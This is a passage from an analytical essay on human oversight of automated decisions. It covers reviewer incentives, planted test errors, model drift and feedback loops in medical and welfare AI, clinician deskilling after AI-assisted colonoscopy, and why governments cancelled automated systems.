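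A fine for each missed error would give the caseworker the same incentive at far less expense, because the institution would rarely collect it. But few caseworkers could pay $1,111, and even a conscientious one would miss one error in ten. The institution would also have to learn of the error, and someone who is wrongly refused and gives up may never report it.

Most doctors and caseworkers would say they check because it's their job, and the model can include that motive. If missing an error would trouble a reviewer as much as losing $200, she will check without any reward until the machine's error rate falls to about 0.56%. Below that rate, conscience isn't enough to keep her checking either. Putting a dollar value on conscience is crude, but it suggests why careful people might check less as their tools improve, even if they are as decent as before.

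### Newer versions of the problem

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that no contract can escape the paradox if pay depends only on whether results are right. Their proof covers random spot checks, bonuses for a good overall record and payments for agreeing with colleagues. With a simple reward per correct result, the necessary pay grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. For more elaborate schemes, the minimum they derive grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*p*, but still without limit.

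Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, reach a similar result without making the machine more accurate. They assume that AI saves more effort on passable work than on careful work. Say careful work costs an employee $10 of effort and careless work $6, and careless work turns out fine 80% of the time. The employer must then pay at least $20 for a good result to make care worthwhile:

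$$\frac{10-6}{1-0.8}=20$$

If AI cuts the two costs to $8 and $2, both kinds of work become easier, but the figure rises to $30. The employer may then prefer to offer a worse job at lower pay and accept carelessness. In the model, this can leave both sides worse off. An example of such a change would be a hospital that had its radiologists merely approve reports.

The reviewer in these models knows how good the machine is, whereas real staff have to guess. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited effort among many projects. If she judges the machine correctly, a better one always increases their combined output, because she can spend less time on each project and finish more. If she overrates it, she cuts back too far, and over some range a better machine lowers their output. If she underrates it, output still rises, but more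 slowly. Correcting her beliefs would then be an easy remedy. But Qi and Wang also cite work by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are.

Bastani and Cachon's third response, choosing a worse machine, has some support from other researchers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes earlier work by Athey and colleagues in which an organisation may do best to limit its investment in AI reliability so that people keep gathering information. Dell'Acqua draws a similar lesson from his study of recruiters. In a hospital or benefits office, this would mean knowingly giving some people worse advice to keep staff attentive. Dell'Acqua's figures don't justify that, because the better tool alone beat every group except the one with perfect advice.

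### Planting errors

To keep reviewers checking, Yin and colleagues propose planting wrong answers among the machine's real ones and paying a bonus to reviewers who catch them. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the institution plants, even if the machine makes very few.

If a share *ρ* of files contain a planted error, a check is worth making once the bonus reaches *c*/(*ρd*). With the same figures as before and an error planted in one file in 20, that is about $22. A reviewer who checks everything collects the bonus on 4.5% of her files, so the bonus costs the institution about $1 a file, the same as the check costs her. This cost is the same whether the machine errs once in ten cases or once in 10,000.

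Planting errors among the cases reviewers check would let an institution measure the share they catch, which override rates don't show. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

Reviewers mustn't be able to recognise the planted errors, so Yin and colleagues suggest either making realistic changes to the machine's answers or reusing mistakes people have caught before. In a benefits office, old mistakes in closed cases would be safer, because if staff overlook a false "refuse" on a live file, someone has to intercept the letter before it reaches an eligible claimant.

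A more serious gap is that the model's reviewers sometimes miss an error but never overturn a correct answer. Real reviewers do, and a bonus for catching errors would tempt them to do it more often. Recruiters using Dell'Acqua's weaker tool wrongly overturned nearly a quarter of all its recommendations. An institution that plants errors would therefore also have to count and penalize wrongful overrides.

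### Making the machine's weak spots visible

The Wharton summary recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 claims, and 90 of them fall among 500 claims with foreign documents. The error rate on those 500 is 18%, so a reward of about $6 a file is enough to keep a reviewer checking. If the errors were scattered evenly, she would need $111 a file on all 10,000. Checking only the 500 would let the other ten errors through unseen, and an institution that divides its cases always accepts this kind of loss.

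*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial published in 2026, tested a way to help doctors catch an AI system's errors. All 72 doctors had AI training and could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and three of its recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating that three language models from different families gave the recommendation. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

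This is the best direct evidence for any remedy here, though the gain could be quite small, and nobody can tell which of the two signals produced it. The obvious risk is that all the models make the same mistake. The light would then be green, and a doctor who had learned to rely on it would have less reason than before to check.

### Judging first, audits and caseloads

An institution can ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the machine's advice. In an online experiment that Zana Buçinca and her co-authors reported in 2021, people relied less on wrong advice with this and similar designs than when the advice simply came with an explanation. They still relied on wrong advice at times, and they liked these designs least.

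Reviewers who record their own view before seeing the machine's can still give way to it afterwards. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why trainee radiologists changed their first assessment of a mammogram after seeing the AI's. When they changed the rating itself, the reasons were fairly evenly spread: the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked, they just trusted it more than themselves, or the reason was unclear. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust. Recording the first view at least lets a supervisor see these changes and ask about them. But it takes as long as doing the job without the machine, so it makes most sense for a sample of cases or for decisions that are hard to undo.

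Ordinary audits are better at encouraging care than at measuring it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people held accountable for their decisions showed less automation bias. But if the system errs once in 1,000 cases, an auditor who rereads 1,000 files can expect to find only one machine error, which is far too few to estimate what share the reviewers catch. An auditor could instead check what reviewers did, such as whether they opened a claimant's letter before refusing her claim. The contracting paradox arises only because employers can't see effort, so they can pay directly for any part of checking they can see. However, staff may learn to open letters without reading them.

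Lighter caseloads have indirect support. Time pressure and complex tasks may both increase over-reliance, according to the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, and the people in the flight simulator stayed alert when they had nothing else to do. In the contracting model, a heavy caseload raises *c*. If a check costs a hurried caseworker $3 of her time instead of $1, all the rewards in the table triple. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) advises organisations to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. An agency that buys software to give each caseworker twice as many files leaves them less time to check each one.

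## Whether a system stays as accurate as it was when approved

A caseworker who almost never finds a mistake may be careless, or the software may rarely make one. But the agency's evidence of the software's accuracy usually comes from tests before approval, and accuracy can fall afterwards through drift, as people, records or practices change. Feedback loops can also distort the records that the agency uses to judge or retrain the system. Sometimes the agency can't tell how accurate the system is, because it never learns what would have happened to the people it refused or detained.

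### How models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested how well models predict as they age after training. They applied four common kinds of model to each of 32 datasets on hospital waiting times, flight delays, share prices and weather. In thousands of simulated launches, they trained a model on one year of data and compared its error at launch with its error on later data. Performance got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

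The researchers had picked data without sudden jumps and models that predicted well at first. Even so, one neural network was accurate for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model stayed accurate on the same data. In other cases the typical error barely changed but the worst errors grew, so someone who monitored only the average error would have missed the problem.

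None of these models diagnosed patients, and *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against using the 91% to estimate how many medical tools will decay.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) gives more direct evidence from four clinical systems that one large healthcare organisation used unchanged for 18 to 24 months. The ranking score is the chance that a system gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The calibration slope is 1 when the predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme.

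| What the system predicts | Ranking score before use | Ranking score from month 6 | Slope before use | Slope from month 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration usually worsened first. In the first six months, the intensive care system's ranking score fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its calibration slope had already dropped to 0.88. This is a problem for selective automation, which relies on the system's stated confidence. With a slope of 0.71 and no other change, predictions marked as 97% certain would be correct only about 92% of the time.

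Changes in the patients explained little of the decline. It was more closely associated with missing and late data, such as vital signs that nurses hadn't yet entered or laboratory results still pending when the system ran. A hospital can count missing inputs the same day, but it may wait two to eight weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. The study covers only four systems and shows associations, so it doesn't prove that late data caused the decline, but it suggests that a hospital should monitor its data feeds as well as its error rate. In the hospital that Gaube and colleagues describe, clinical safety officers monitor the scan-reading tool for drift.

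### The Epic sepsis model

A system can also be less accurate than expected from its first day in use because it has moved to a new place. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US medical records company, released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own patients and published the results in 2021. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

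This result differed from Epic's own partly because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its warnings may have concerned patients whom doctors had already begun to treat. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the model's ranking scores in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A test done elsewhere therefore might not have shown a hospital how well the model would work on its own patients.

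### When prevention looks like error

A correct prediction can lead staff to prevent the very thing it predicted. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a system that predicts which patients with sepsis will have a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. With invented numbers, the loop runs like this:

1. The system flags 1,000 patients, 400 of whom would have the fall if nobody stepped in.
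2. Doctors give all 1,000 fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevents half of the 400 falls.
3. The records now show 200 falls, so the system's warnings seem to be right 20% of the time instead of 40%.
4. The hospital retrains the system on these records. The new version treats such patients as safer than they are and flags fewer of them.
5. Doctors don't treat the patients it no longer flags, and some of them have the fall.

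A hospital that judged the system at step 3 might withdraw it just after it had helped prevent 200 emergencies. Retraining the system instead would undo some of the benefit.

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) simulated such loops with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. The simulations varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked, and each model was set to catch 90% of the patients who had the outcome. After one retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it left unflagged.

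Even a model that is never retrained can spoil the data for another. Using a model to prevent kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed. The researchers found that a new model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when it was built after a kidney model had been in use. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

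The size of these losses depends on assumptions about doctors and treatments that a hospital can rarely check in advance. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid proposes keeping a record of which patients' care a prediction influenced. This is sensible however large the losses are, because without such a record nobody can later tell a false alarm from a successful treatment.

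### When harm looks like accuracy

The opposite loop is more dangerous, because the system's score can rise while patients get worse care. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give fewer dying patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre treats only those a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for people with fast-growing tumours, so the centre stops treating them. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the people it would have helped.

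Suppose there are 1,000 patients of each kind:

| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | Model's ranking score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 700 | 500 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 700 | 300 | 0.70 |

Under the new policy, 200 more people die within six months. The policy also widens the gap in survival between the two groups, which makes the model better at distinguishing them. A centre that checked only the model's accuracy would find no problem.

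van Amsterdam and his co-authors worked out when this happens in a simple setting, where the hospital used to treat everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. If the hospital treated everyone before and now withholds treatment from patients with a poor forecast, a rising ranking score means harm. If it treated no one before and now treats those at high risk, a *falling* score means the treatment is working. They also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, it has made no useful difference. Either the treatments stayed the same, or changing them had no effect on the outcome.

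This changes how much calibration counts as evidence, but only where the decision affects the outcome being predicted. A benefits office's decision can't change a claimant's income last March, so an eligibility system ought to stay calibrated. To test a system that guides treatment, van Amsterdam and his colleagues would give it to randomly chosen caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Balcarcel and colleagues also favour such trials, but point out that they can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

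Retraining makes this loop worse. In another hypothetical case from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Patients like this one don't get ECMO, and they die. After retraining on those deaths, the model puts their chance at 0%. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital can't tell because it has no recent cases of such patients receiving it.

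*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in retraining to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Doctors could also learn from patients who were treated even though the model predicted a poor outcome. Both remedies need the record Vaid recommends of which patients the predictions influenced, and the second also needs doctors to override the model sometimes.

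### Learning from its own answers

A benefits office's decision doesn't change whether somebody was entitled, but it can make the record of their entitlement wrong. Suppose software gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong, and staff, who accept most of its decisions, override 200. Even if every override is right, 300 mistakes enter the records as confirmed by a caseworker. If the vendor trains the next version on those records, the software will learn the mistakes as correct answers.

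The records also make it hard to recognise a better system. The old software scores 98% against them because staff agreed with it in 9,800 cases. A perfect system would score only 97%, because it would disagree with the 300 mistakes that staff confirmed. An office that relied on these scores would therefore keep the old software.

*Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) reviews research on models that retrain on new cases they have labelled themselves, which can amplify biases in the original data. Having people confirm the labels guards against this only to the extent that they correct the wrong ones.

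### Outcomes that nobody sees

Sometimes the file contains no outcome. When a court keeps a defendant in jail, it never learns whether she would have turned up for her court date if released, and a bank doesn't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, because earlier decisions determine whose outcomes anyone sees. Liu and colleagues cite work on lending in which tests on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of an algorithm's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

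A benefits office can usually find out whether it was right to refuse a claim, but only by investigating. In the example of a million claims, it refused 77,000 people, 28,500 of them wrongly. If only one in ten of those 28,500 appeals and wins, the office learns of 2,850 errors, and under 4% of its refusals seem wrong, when 37% are. If the software then drifts towards refusing more people, the office's recorded errors could fall while its decisions get worse, because it will make fewer wrongful payments, which its auditors can find, and more wrongful refusals, which they mostly can't.

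Even recorded outcomes may be poor substitutes for what the institution wants to know. Courts often use rearrest to measure reoffending, for example. If police start patrolling a district more heavily, rearrests there may rise even if reoffending does not, and a risk score may then seem more or less accurate than before.

### Agreement at 98%, accuracy at 89%

Suppose an office approves a system that is 95% accurate and loses two percentage points a year, while staff go on confirming 98% of its outputs. These are the results for every 10,000 claims:

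| Years since approval | System's accuracy | Outputs that staff confirm | System's errors | Errors left if every override is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95% | 98% | 500 | 300 |
| 1 | 93% | 98% | 700 | 500 |
| 2 | 91% | 98% | 900 | 700 |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 1,100 | 900 |

Even if every override is right, wrong decisions triple in three years, but a manager who tracks the agreement rate sees the same figure every year.

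The office can detect the decline by having caseworkers decide a random sample of claims without seeing the system's output. The system processes the same claims in the background. Where its decision differs from the caseworker's, a senior official investigates and establishes the right answer.

How many claims this takes depends on how small a fall the office wants to detect. If accuracy was $p_0$ at approval and is now $p_1$, a sample of

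$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed.

| Fall in accuracy | Claims needed |
| --- | --- |
| 95% to 93% | about 1,030 |
| 95% to 91% | about 280 |
| 95% to 89% | about 130 |

So checking 130 claims would probably reveal three years of decline, but detecting it after one year takes about 1,030. At 20 minutes a claim, that would occupy one caseworker for about nine weeks, which is manageable for an agency with a million claims but a burden for a small council. The formula assumes that the original 95% is exact. If it was also estimated from a sample, the office would need about 2,200 claims in each sample to detect a two-point fall.

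The caseworkers will make mistakes too, so a disagreement doesn't always mean the system is wrong. Suppose they are 93% accurate without it, each claim has only two possible answers, and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's. They would then agree with it on about 89% of claims at approval and 84% three years later, so the office could see the decline before the senior official reviews the disputed files. But if caseworkers and the system tend to misread the same documents, they will agree on more wrong answers, and the office will underestimate the problem. The senior official should therefore also investigate some of the claims on which they agree.

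A random sample of all claims may include few from the group for which the system has become less accurate. If the whole two-point fall came from the tenth of claimants with irregular earnings, accuracy for them would have dropped from 95% to 75%. Checking two dozen of their claims separately would probably be enough to reveal that drop.

This check is no help where nobody can establish the right answer, such as how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

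### The case that decay is manageable

Supporters of automation can accept all of this and reply that decline is neither certain nor hard to deal with. Some of the models that Vela and colleagues tested stayed accurate for years. Some medical models also work well in new places. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, found that another sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, had ranking scores between 0.906 and 0.960 at four sites. That is evidence about different places rather than later years, but the Epic model had failed when it was used in different places.

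Hospitals can also monitor a system for declining performance, for example with a control chart that adds up small deviations, so that a slow decline eventually triggers an alarm even if no single month looks bad. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists several monitoring methods for medical AI but finds few recent reports of monitoring in actual operation. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance and keeping a plan for returning to the previous version. It also recommends that laboratories find the cause of a decline before retraining anything, which seems right. If a system is failing because vital signs arrive late, fixing the data feed will help more than retraining the system to work without them.

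When retraining is the right fix, it requires constant access to recent correct answers, as Vela and his co-authors point out. A benefits office can get these by investigating a sample of cases, but a court can't find out what the people it detains would have done if released.

Human accuracy isn't fixed either. Judges in Kentucky drifted back to their old habits within a few years of a reform, and the gap between harsh federal judges and their colleagues doubled after sentencing guidelines became advisory. Few institutions test their staff every year, so they may notice a decline in the software but not in the people. A system whose accuracy has fallen to 89% is still the better choice if caseworkers are now at 85%. The independent sample helps with this comparison because it also measures the caseworkers on the same claims.

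The strongest reply may be that institutions will replace a system before its decline matters. In the fact-checking experiment and its later projection, accuracy rose from 73% with a 2024 language model to 86% with a 2026 one, a gain that would more than offset a loss of two points a year. Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with ranking scores of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

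But in August 2025, about three years after the new version came out, more than 100 organisations were still using the original, compared with 95 using its successor. The new version also needs local testing. When Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the score that triggered an alert had to be 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another. Only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged at those settings had sepsis. An office that replaces its system therefore still needs an independent sample to find out whether the new one is better on the office's own cases.

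### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act will require continuing checks once its rules for high-risk systems apply, from December 2027 at the earliest. Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Under Article 26, institutions that use the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. Article 15 covers feedback loops only in systems that keep learning while in use, so it fits less well where a vendor freezes a model and retrains it each year on records that staff have confirmed. Canada's directive already requires federal departments to monitor the outcomes of their automated systems on a schedule.

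Medical regulators' guidance on monitoring focuses mostly on whether predictions stay accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found this focus in the US Food and Drug Administration's guiding principles from 2021 and 2023 and in a 2023 paper from the European Medicines Agency. The radiotherapy model could therefore pass such monitoring while it harmed patients. The US agency lets manufacturers describe future updates when they first seek approval, so that they needn't apply again for each one. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* criticises device regulation more broadly, describing it as one-time validation followed by periodic surveillance. That approach assumes that a system stays stable as long as its surroundings do.

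None of these rules explicitly requires people to decide a random sample of cases without the system. Physicians in Utah's prescription pilot will keep checking a sample each month, but they review renewals the system has already issued. The state will therefore learn how often physicians object to the system's answers, but not how often they would have reached the same answers themselves.

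## Whether an institution can take a decision back after automating it

Suppose an office's checks show that its software has fallen from 95% to 89% accuracy. Caseworkers used to be right 93% of the time, so giving the claims back to them would make sense if they were still that accurate. But they haven't decided a routine claim for three years, and some have left. Whether the office can go back depends on how much of their old ability remains. The most direct evidence comes from medicine, and most of it concerns colonoscopy.

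### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI tools can raise this rate by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such a tool performed without it.

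Four Polish centres installed the AI tool in late 2021 as part of a trial. It switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after, excluding the first 100 at each centre after installation. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

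| | Before the tool | After, tool off | After, tool on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If the tool caused the fall, then in about six of every 100 patients examined without AI, doctors missed an adenoma they would have caught a few months earlier, before they began using the tool. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change.

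### Lost skill or different patients

The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the doctors may have been rushed or tired. However, the study counted only diagnostic examinations, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than that count.

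A change in the patients is harder to rule out. People from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas, and the researchers didn't know why 37% of all the patients had come. Detection was lower than before even with the tool on. That fits a change in the patients, but it would also fit doctors having become less watchful whether or not the tool was on, with the tool making up for part of the loss.

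Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and wondered whether they had just changed their habits. That would be much better for an institution that wants to take a decision back, because people can probably change a habit faster than relearn a skill.

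van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggest that doctors who use AI may shift their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### Doctors who gave the tool back

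A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 is closer to what an institution would do if it reversed automation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 5,013 examinations, carried out before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after it was removed.

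| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last periods. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the tool.

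The trial doesn't rule out a smaller loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors had an average of 17 more months of practice by the last period, and any improvement from that practice could have hidden a small loss. Each doctor had also used the tool for only about 70 to 310 examinations, far fewer than in five years of daily use.

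A longer study from Japan is also reassuring. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms, and found that detection in the other rooms did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team. A critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. It suggests that the tool may distract doctors with trivial growths. That would be a reason to remove the tool, but it isn't evidence that doctors had lost skill.

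Deskilling may soon be harder to study. The US Veterans Health Administration compared 42 facilities that received an AI tool with 97 that didn't, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% with the tool and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% without it. The agency therefore decided to buy the tool for all its facilities, which is reasonable for patients but removes the comparison group. The study's first author, Jason Dominitz, still lists deskilling among the open questions.

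### Why the way back is longer

Two mathematical models from autumn 2026 explore what happens if practice maintains skill and reliance on AI wears it away. In both, many people do the same task, either alone or with AI, and tend to copy colleagues who are doing better. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, gives each person a skill *s* between 0 and 1, which changes at the rate

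$$\frac{ds}{dt}=\begin{cases}\lambda(1-s) & \text{working alone}\\ -\lambda s & \text{relying on AI}\end{cases}$$

In the model, work done alone is worth *s*, the worker's skill, and work done with AI is worth *b*, regardless of skill. If everyone starts as an expert (*s* = 1), AI spreads only when *b* rises above 1. After years of reliance on AI, skill is close to zero. Someone who goes back to working alone does badly at first, so few colleagues copy her, and she may give up before her skill recovers. Independent work therefore spreads again only if *b* falls below 0.32, or below 0.49 if people learn twice as fast. This threshold does not depend on how fast they lost the skill.

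Between 0.32 and 1, people with the same AI can all end up working alone or all relying on it, depending on what they did before. This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap. In its main example, people adopt AI en masse when its value reaches 0.925 and give it up only when its value falls to 0.325. The model also assumes that AI becomes less valuable as more people use it, because their work becomes alike. That effect matters for essays or designs but hardly for benefit claims.

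A benefits office could face the same gap. Suppose caseworkers are right on 93% of claims when they decide them regularly and 80% after years of relying on software, and that every six months of practice halves the difference. The software is now right on 89%. If the caseworkers had stayed in practice, the office should switch back at once. If they hadn't, they would do worse than the software for about the first ten months after the switch, and it would take about 27 months in total for their extra correct decisions to make up for their extra mistakes. A manager judged only on this year's error rate would keep the software.

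Nobody has tested these models in an institution. The researchers chose the numbers to show how the mechanism works, not from hospital or agency data. In both models, people choose how to work by watching their peers, whereas an agency can order all its staff to go back to making the decisions themselves on the same day. But those staff would still start with whatever skill they had left. The Norwegian results suggest that they could keep most of their skill after a short period of use, but there is little evidence about longer periods.

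### When nobody teaches the juniors

Staff who have lost a skill can practise it again, but an institution that stops training newcomers may eventually have nobody who ever had the skill. Bainbridge feared this would happen with the second generation of plant operators.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026; first circulated in 2025) presents a model of how this could happen even if young people still find jobs. In the model, novices learn by working beside an expert and later become as skilled as that expert was. Much of the knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that the expert can't fully write it down. In exchange for the chance to learn, novices do routine work for low wages. Once machines can do that work, the best experts need fewer novices, so some novices learn from less skilled experts instead.

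Suppose an outstanding specialist, who scores 100 on some scale of skill, needs six juniors. Software then takes over half the routine work, so three of the juniors move to a colleague who scores 70. The two specialists may now get more done between them, but if juniors become as skilled as whoever trains them, the next generation, which will train the one after it, will average 85 instead of 100.

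The result can reverse if the software cuts the specialist's supervision work enough for her to run more teams, because she may then train more juniors than before. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits a loss of training better than a gain, though that evidence shows weaker job prospects for juniors in occupations exposed to AI and doesn't yet track whom they learn from. The model also describes a whole economy in which novices compete for the best teachers, but a single hospital or agency could decide to give its juniors cases that software could have handled.

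An agency that doesn't train new caseworkers after automating a decision will lose its experienced staff faster than it may expect. If an office of 40 caseworkers loses 10% of them a year and trains no replacements, it will have about 19 after seven years.

### Staff, money, suppliers and forms

Lost budget and staff, as well as lost skill, can make it hard to take a decision back. Suppose a caseworker takes 20 minutes per claim and works 1,500 hours a year. An agency with a million claims a year needs 222 caseworkers. If software approves 923,000 claims and staff see only the 77,000 it would have refused, the agency needs 17. If each caseworker costs £40,000 a year, dismissing the other 205 saves £8.2 million a year, which the government will soon be spending on something else. To take the decisions back, the agency would have to secure the funding again, then recruit and train 205 people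 while claims piled up.

A supplier can make it more expensive to take a decision back. It may hold the claim records in a format that only its software can read, or charge for handing them over. It can also raise the price once the staff have gone. In Lambiotte's model, even a temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices, can leave people relying on AI after it ends. An agency that adopts a system at an introductory price should therefore ask whether it would still want the system at full price, and budget for the full price.

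Procedures change too. An agency may redesign its form around the fields that the software reads and drop the box where claimants explained their circumstances. Even skilled caseworkers who took over from the software would then lack information that their predecessors had. To take the decision back, the agency would need a new form, and perhaps new letters and deadlines.

These problems mostly arise when an institution automates the decision itself. Kentucky's judges could easily return to their old habits after getting risk scores because they still made the decisions themselves.

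### Sixty-one systems that governments stopped or paused

Governments do abandon automated systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 systems that public bodies had cancelled, paused or banned: 33 in North America, 11 in continental Europe, 10 in the UK, and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. More than half were in policing and justice, 12 in welfare and benefits, and only one in health.

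Several reasons usually worked together, so these counts overlap:

| Reason for stopping | Systems |
| --- | --- |
| Officials doubted that it worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical official review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
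| The company withdrew it | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Only 31 of the 61 cases involved systems already in use. Another 18 were bans or moratoriums, mostly imposed before any use. Nine systems ended after a pilot and three during development. Of the 31, 18 ended because of an official review or legal challenge, and 17 involved critical media coverage. Ending a system therefore often took outside pressure, and it could take years. The Dutch welfare fraud system SyRI lasted from 2014 to 2020, and Durham police in England used a tool from 2016 to 2020 to predict reoffending.

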